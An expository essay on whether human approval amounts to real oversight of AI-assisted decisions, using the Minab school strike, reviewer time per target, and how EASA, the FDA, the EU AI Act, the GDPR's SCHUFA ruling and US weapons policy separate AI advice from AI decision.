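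Palantir disputes this. The company told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software had caused the error. Paro and Yirak (2026) report in *Geneva's Empty KILLER ROBOT Mandate* that Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, has called Bloomberg's account inaccurate. Sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blame people for the error. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (2026) notes that nothing published so far shows that an AI independently decided to attack the school.

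An analyst reportedly noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. If this is right, a reviewer who looked only at the target's entry could have studied it for an hour without learning about the school. More time would have helped only if the reviewer had used it to look at recent satellite images, which showed walls, separate entrances and a playground and might have revealed the school. The note in the separate system is an example of a constrained decision, while not looking at the images, if nobody did, would be a failure of checking.

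An article in Lawfare argues that the fault lies in the Pentagon's process for selecting targets, whether or not AI was part of it. This is a persuasive explanation of a single error. But a faulty record does more damage when the process handles more targets with less time for each, so the software's speed matters even if it worked as intended.

### Does approval show control?

The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission of the US House of Representatives held a hearing on military AI on 16 September 2026. The commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists witnesses from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch and the Carnegie Endowment, among others. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports the witnesses' central point that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions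 made with AI. An operator can press an approval button without having checked the decision.

Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, has said that AI helps staff get through large amounts of information quickly while humans keep the final authority over what to attack and when. His statement and the testimony can both be true, because he is describing who has the authority and the witnesses are asking whether that person can use it. Records of how long reviewers spent on each target and what evidence they opened would help settle the disagreement more than further assurances about authority.

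Defence officials also argue that the US must not be slower than its opponents. "We absolutely have to stay ahead," Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told a Senate committee, according to Good Morning America's *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI* (2026). Delay can do harm, since a missile launcher that moves or fires while someone checks its location may kill people whom a faster decision would have saved. Analysts worn out by sixteen hours of video make mistakes too.

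The argument is weaker for fixed targets than for urgent ones, because a building that has stood in the same place for years will usually still be there after another half hour of checking. The time AI saves on collecting and combining information can be used for longer checks or for more targets. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg said the order for an overwhelming air assault shortened the time for finalising targets in Iran. If so, the lack of time came largely from a decision about the size and pace of the campaign, and commanders could have made a different decision with the same software.

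The War on the Rocks article accepts that militaries can't keep their present form of oversight at this speed, and proposes that allied governments agree in advance which judgements must stay human. It draws on British practice, in which a legal adviser considers whether forces could lawfully strike a target and a policy adviser considers whether they should. In its example, an enemy commander is staying near an important cultural site while taking part in secret ceasefire talks. A strike would be lawful but would probably end the talks, and the commander is about to leave. The article argues that no algorithm can resolve this choice and that a person has to make it and answer for it.

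Fixing such judgements in advance would let people spend their time where it matters most, rather than evenly across everything the software produces. But someone has to recognise which cases need that judgement. If the software does the sorting and has no information about the talks, the case will look routine. The article warns of this "triage trap", in which AI determines which options a commander ever sees. The losses from filtering described earlier also apply here.

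### More checking or another signature

The review-time relation helps to separate remedies that give people more opportunity to find errors from those that only record their consent.

| Remedy | Effect on checking |
|---|---|
| A named person must approve every case | None by itself |
| Two people from the same staff must approve every case | Halves the time each has per case |
| More reviewers | More time per case |
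| An earlier start to the review | More time per case, but information may go out of date |
| A limit on the number of cases | More time per case, with fewer actions |
| Software that looks for contradictory evidence | Quicker checks, but only of data it can reach |
| A record of the evidence opened and time spent | None beforehand, but it can expose empty approvals later |

Many proposed laws concentrate on the first row. *Beyer, Barrett, Jacobs Introduce Bipartisan Legislation Requiring Human Control Over Autonomous Weapons* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, announced the Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act. The act would require meaningful human oversight or a human decision-maker for intentionally lethal strikes, and would write into law the "appropriate levels of human judgment" that the US directive on autonomous weapons already calls for. Just Security reviewed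 the military AI bills introduced in the Senate in May and June 2026 and found that nearly all require some human control but leave open how much time and information a reviewer needs. One of them, from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, would at least send uncertain or unusual outputs to a person for additional review, although a stale record that the software treats as reliable would not trigger that review.

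The US military already had staff whose job was to look for civilians near targets. ProPublica reports that about 200 people worked on preventing and investigating civilian harm under a plan adopted in 2022. At Central Command, a team of ten shrank to one, and only a handful of positions came back during operations in Iran, according to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI*. If ten such reviewers worked eight hours each and shared 100 targets, they would have 48 minutes per target. One reviewer with 1,000 targets would have about 29 seconds per target. The loss of nine reviewers and the tenfold rise in targets would each cut the time per target to a tenth, and together they would cut it to a hundredth.

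Software can do some of the checking that people don't have time for. After the Minab strike, Zee News reports, Palantir added tools to Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. A person familiar with the tools said they had already found some anomalies. The War on the Rocks article proposes a broader check, an AI that continuously generates legal, ethical and strategic arguments against targeting recommendations. Both ideas add checking capacity, because the number of automated checks can grow with the number of targets. But a checking program that reads the same database as the program it checks would have missed the analyst's note about the school, unless someone had first connected that database to the system that held the note. Reviewers also have to resolve the program's warnings, which would number 250 a day if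 it flagged 5% of 5,000 daily targets.

A minimum review time would turn the relation into a limit on the pace of work:

maximum cases = (reviewers × hours available) / minimum review time.

Twenty reviewers working ten hours each and spending at least 30 minutes on each target could approve at most 400 targets a day. A commander who wanted 1,000 would need 50 reviewers, or would have to lower the minimum openly and take responsibility for that. Urgent threats would need a separate rule, since the threat may last less than half an hour. Reviewers would also need access to the evidence. Even then, they could wait out the 30 minutes without thinking, or open the evidence and still miss an error, as students did in the space-capsule experiment.

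## How laws and safety rules separate advice from decision

Most existing rules classify software by whether it gives advice or makes decisions, and put heavier duties on software that decides. Developers therefore have a reason to present a product as advice. European and US regulators use four tests to tell the two apart: what function the software performs, whether a professional can review the basis for its output, whether its task is only preparatory, and how closely people follow its output in practice.

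### EASA's levels

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) classifies AI by function, using the four-function model of Parasuraman and colleagues. The second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, from 2024, sets out six levels. In this scheme, authority means the ability to make a decision without the other party's approval.

| Level | What the AI does | User's authority | What the user can do |
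|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | Helps to acquire or analyse information | Full | Choose the action |
| 1B | Helps to choose an action | Full | Choose the action |
| 2A | Decides and acts under the user's direction | Full | Cross-check every decision and intervene in every action |
| 2B | Decides and acts under supervision, partly independently | Partial | Intervene in every action |
| 3A | Decides and acts within safeguards | Limited | Override the AI for safety after an alert |
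| 3B | Decides and acts alone | None | Nothing |

EASA classes help with information as 1A and help with choosing as 1B. A prediction is 1A, while a suggested radio frequency that the pilot can accept or change is 1B. A list that shows only some of the possible actions is also 1B, and the pilot who chooses from it keeps full authority under EASA's definition, even though the list limits the choice.

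The boundary between 1B and 2A is less clear. In one passage, EASA allows automatic action at level 1 and treats it as irrelevant to the classification. In another, it puts software that automatically carries out a human's decision at 2A. An AI that operates the switches once a grid operator approves could therefore be classed as level 1 or 2A. EASA tells developers to assume the higher level when in doubt, which would make such a system 2A.

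A system's level reflects its highest capability and stays fixed, so a program that usually displays information but occasionally recommends an action is always level 1B. The level and the severity of a possible failure together determine which of EASA's objectives apply. EASA expects every developer to document the users, their tasks and the operating conditions, and to involve users in design and testing. At level 2A, the human and the AI have a fixed division of tasks, and the AI reports its decisions and actions. A level 2B system must also communicate with the user, maintain a shared understanding of the situation and reassign tasks as the situation changes.

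These levels are not yet binding. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, which cover levels 1 and 2 according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. A paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities still lists them as a proposal (EASA, 2026). The agency has also drafted a third issue of the concept paper, which covers level 3, and took comments on it until 12 August (EASA, 2026).

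### Whether a doctor can review the basis

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices. Under a law passed in 2016, decision support for health professionals is not a device if it meets four criteria:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals.
- It works with medical information, such as a patient's records or treatment guidelines.
- It supports a professional or gives them recommendations.
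- It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they need not rely primarily on it.

FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software*, final guidance from January 2026, explains how the agency interprets these criteria. AI that reads mammograms fails the first criterion, even if the radiologist is free to disagree with the AI's reading.

The 2026 guidance is more lenient towards software that recommends a single action. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains that the FDA now intends to exercise enforcement discretion if only one option is clinically appropriate, meaning that the software may legally be a device but the agency does not plan to enforce the device rules. The change is sensible where the only other option is a treatment no doctor should choose, since adding it would not give the doctor a real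 choice. But the National Law Review points out that the guidance does not explain how the FDA will judge whether an option is the only appropriate one. In a difficult case, the doctor may have to answer that same question.

The FDA used to consider time pressure when judging whether software supports a professional or directs them. JD Supra's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* reports that the agency has dropped this factor from that criterion, along with automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine. However, Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) found that time pressure now counts under the criterion on independent review, so the FDA's overall approach to urgent decisions is the same as before. Time pressure fits better under this criterion, because a doctor with thirty seconds may be unable to review even a well-explained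 recommendation. But the FDA still has not defined "time-critical", and the National Law Review found at least one passage that still applies the old reading.

Whether risk-scoring software counts as a device can depend on how soon the predicted event would occur. According to Arnall Golden Gregory's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator*, software that predicts future cardiovascular risk from established data such as blood pressure and smoking history can fall outside the definition of a device, but software that predicts an imminent event is a device. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) instead places a similar cardiovascular score under enforcement discretion. The developer avoids the FDA's requirements on either reading, but on Cooley's the agency could withdraw its discretion without any change in the law.

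The FDA's test usefully includes time and evidence, which operators need to catch an error. But it assesses whether professionals can review the basis for a recommendation, and provides little information about whether they actually do so.

### Preparatory tasks under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act lists high-risk uses of AI, including credit scoring, the dispatch of emergency services and safety components in electricity supply. Article 6(3) exempts a system in one of these areas if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it does not materially influence the outcome of a decision. The exemption covers four kinds of task: performing a narrow procedural task, improving work a human has already completed, detecting departures from past patterns of decisions, and preparing for an assessment, such as by indexing or translating the documents in a case file.

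A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if its task is preparatory. Profiling means automatically evaluating aspects of a person, such as their health, finances or behaviour. Most systems that produce risk scores about people therefore cannot use the exemption, but those that score equipment may still qualify.

Developers decide for themselves whether they qualify. They must register the system and document their assessment, which national authorities can ask to see. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, keeps these duties but shortens the registration form.

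Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to be designed so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of their own tendency to over-rely on it, interpret its output, and disregard, override or stop it. With some exceptions, two competent people must separately confirm an identification made remotely from biometric data before anyone acts on it. The article sets no minimum number of reviewers for other high-risk systems and no minimum review time for any system.

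The Digital Omnibus postponed Article 6(3) and Article 14 without rewording them. The rules for the listed uses will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028. EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, lists the Act as in force, but as of late 2026 developers do not yet have to meet these requirements. Systems already on the market when the rules start to apply will be exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

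The amendments also narrow the definition of "safety component". AI used only for non-safety aspects of user assistance, convenience or efficiency no longer qualifies, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A developer can't avoid the rules just by calling a safety tool an assistant. Civil aviation remains mostly outside the Act's direct requirements, but EU aviation rules must take those requirements into account.

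### When a credit score is the decision

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, uses a test based on actual influence over the decision. Article 22 restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Organisations may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents.

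In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice applied this article to SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a loan to a woman, identified as OQ, after receiving negative information from the agency. When she asked SCHUFA for the data behind her score, it gave her the score and described its method in general terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision.

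The score clearly came from automated processing and a refused loan affected OQ, so the dispute was over whether a score can itself be a decision. The Court held that it can if a third party "draws strongly" on the score to establish, implement or end a contract with the person. Verfassungsblog (2023) identifies two reasons for this conclusion. First, the German court had described how banks refused the loan in almost all cases when the score was insufficient. Second, if only the lender made a decision, OQ could not use the right to an explanation of automated decisions against SCHUFA, the company that knew how the score worked.

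Boardman, in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*, notes that the ruling puts the duties of Article 22 on the credit agency as well as the lender. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* explains that the score could count as a decision even if people at the bank took part, because they almost always followed it. The Court did not set a percentage for how often a score must be followed to count as a decision. According to Michalsons, a law firm, the Court returned the case to the court in Wiesbaden to decide whether a German exemption permits this kind of scoring.

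The apparent conflict between this and the AI Act is small in practice. The Act can reduce a developer's duties when a system plays a preparatory role, but this exemption excludes profiling, which would usually include scoring a person.

### Human judgment over weapons

The AI Act does not cover AI used exclusively for military purposes. The main US policy is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), a directive on autonomy in weapons. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Cove, an Australian Army website, describes this as the principle the US operates under.

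The directive does not define how much judgment is enough. Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* cites a US government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term, because no single level suits every situation. There is a good case for flexibility, since a crew defending a ship from a missile has seconds, while a team planning to strike a building may have days. But a standard with no minimum is hard to violate, and Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) criticises the Pentagon for keeping the ambiguous wording of the 2012 version.

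The directive also excludes systems that are not weapon systems, so it may not cover software that only adds targets to a list, even if the people who approve the list have little time to check it. The directive would then apply to the missile but not to the targeting software, which may be the more autonomous part of the operation.

### One risk score under each test

Suppose a hospital program uses laboratory results and nurses' notes to estimate each patient's risk of collapse within six hours. It shows its inputs but makes no recommendations. Doctors have agreed to consider intensive care for patients above 30%, and their decisions match the score in 97% of cases. No single regulator would apply all the tests to this program, but comparing their results shows where they differ.

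| Test | Result | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| EASA's levels | Level 1A, help with information | The words "transfer to intensive care" would make it 1B |
| FDA guidance | Probably a device, because the danger is imminent | A prediction of risk over ten years |
| AI Act, Article 6(3) | No exemption, because the score profiles patients | A score for equipment |
| SCHUFA judgment | Possibly a decision in itself | Evidence that doctors often reach a different conclusion |
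| Directive 3000.09 | Not covered | Use in a weapon system |

EASA's test gives the lightest classification and the SCHUFA test could give the heaviest, because only the SCHUFA test depends on how often doctors follow the score, which here is 97% of cases. If they followed it in half of cases, the results of the other tests would stay the same. Adding a recommendation would raise the EASA level even if doctors ignored it.

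The AI Act would probably cover this program as a medical device, and Article 6(3) does not apply to high-risk products of that kind. The SCHUFA judgment concerned a company that passed scores to lenders, so courts would have to decide whether it also applies to a hospital that uses its own software.

If the program instead scored transmission lines for the risk of overload, and grid operators followed it just as often, EASA's test would still give level 1A. Neither the GDPR nor the exception for profiling would apply, because a transmission line has no personal data. The developer could seek the preparatory exemption from the AI Act, but would have to show that a score operators almost always follow does not materially influence their decisions. That condition is the only part of these tests that depends on how strongly the score affects what operators do.

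### Drawing the line by design or by influence

A formal line, such as the one between EASA's levels 1A and 1B, lets developers know their duties before they sell the software. Inspectors can check whether the screen shows a recommendation, and they will usually agree with each other. The classification also stays the same when a new customer uses the software less carefully than previous customers.

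The formal line is weak because small design changes can move a product across it without changing what operators do. A developer could delete the recommendation "transfer to intensive care" and instead colour every score above 30% red. Pilots in the diversion experiment found such a mark hard to ignore even without a recommendation. And if each diagnosis has one obvious response, as in the space-capsule experiment, a product that gives only the diagnosis has nearly the same effect as one that also recommends the response, though the line separates them.

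A line by influence is harder to evade, because renaming a recommendation doesn't change how often people follow it. But the rate of agreement is a poor measure of influence, since operators may agree with an AI because they would have reached the same answer anyway. A better measure is

influence = agreement when operators see the output − agreement when they do not.

If doctors agree with the hospital's score in 97% of cases when they see it and 90% when they don't, its influence is 7 percentage points. If they agree in only 60% without seeing it, its influence is 37 points. In the Copenhagen trial, the alert's measured influence was only 2.6 points, even though dispatchers who saw a correct alert recognised the cardiac arrest 93.1% of the time, a rate that could be mistaken for strong reliance.

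An average can also hide which of a program's outputs influence decisions. Suppose 900 of 1,000 patients have low scores and 100 have high ones. Doctors who follow every low score and 70 of the high ones agree with the program in 97% of all cases, but in only 70% of the cases where it signals danger. Analysts in the university security centre showed a similar difference in how often they agreed with the assistant's "benign" and "malicious" verdicts. A regulator would have to choose which rate matters. In the SCHUFA case, the Court relied on what happened after a low score, the result that harmed applicants.

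Measuring how much software influences operators requires hiding the output from some of them or recording their answers before they see it, and neither is possible until people use the software. The developer may also have no control over that influence. SCHUFA's duties depend partly on how lenders behave, and new duties could apply to a hospital program because one hospital is short of doctors.

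A threshold on how often people follow an AI could make decisions worse. For example, a regulator might treat any AI that people follow in more than 90% of cases as the decision-maker. An organisation whose AI chooses between two answers and is right 95% of the time could avoid this classification by overriding it at random in 10% of cases. Accuracy would fall from 95% to 86% (0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05), while human involvement would appear to increase in the records.

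The two kinds of line can work together, with a formal classification before release and a check on influence afterwards. EASA's 2026 conference paper suggests another combination for AI tools that aviation organisations use in their own work. If someone fully and independently verifies a tool's output, the tool may not need qualification, which is formal evidence that it is fit for its purpose. If people rely on the output in safety-related work without such verification, the tool should be qualified in proportion to the risk. An inspector can examine a verification procedure more easily than an operator's state of mind. Independence matters, though, because a doctor who checks the hospital's score against the same laboratory results will not notice a mislabelled blood sample.
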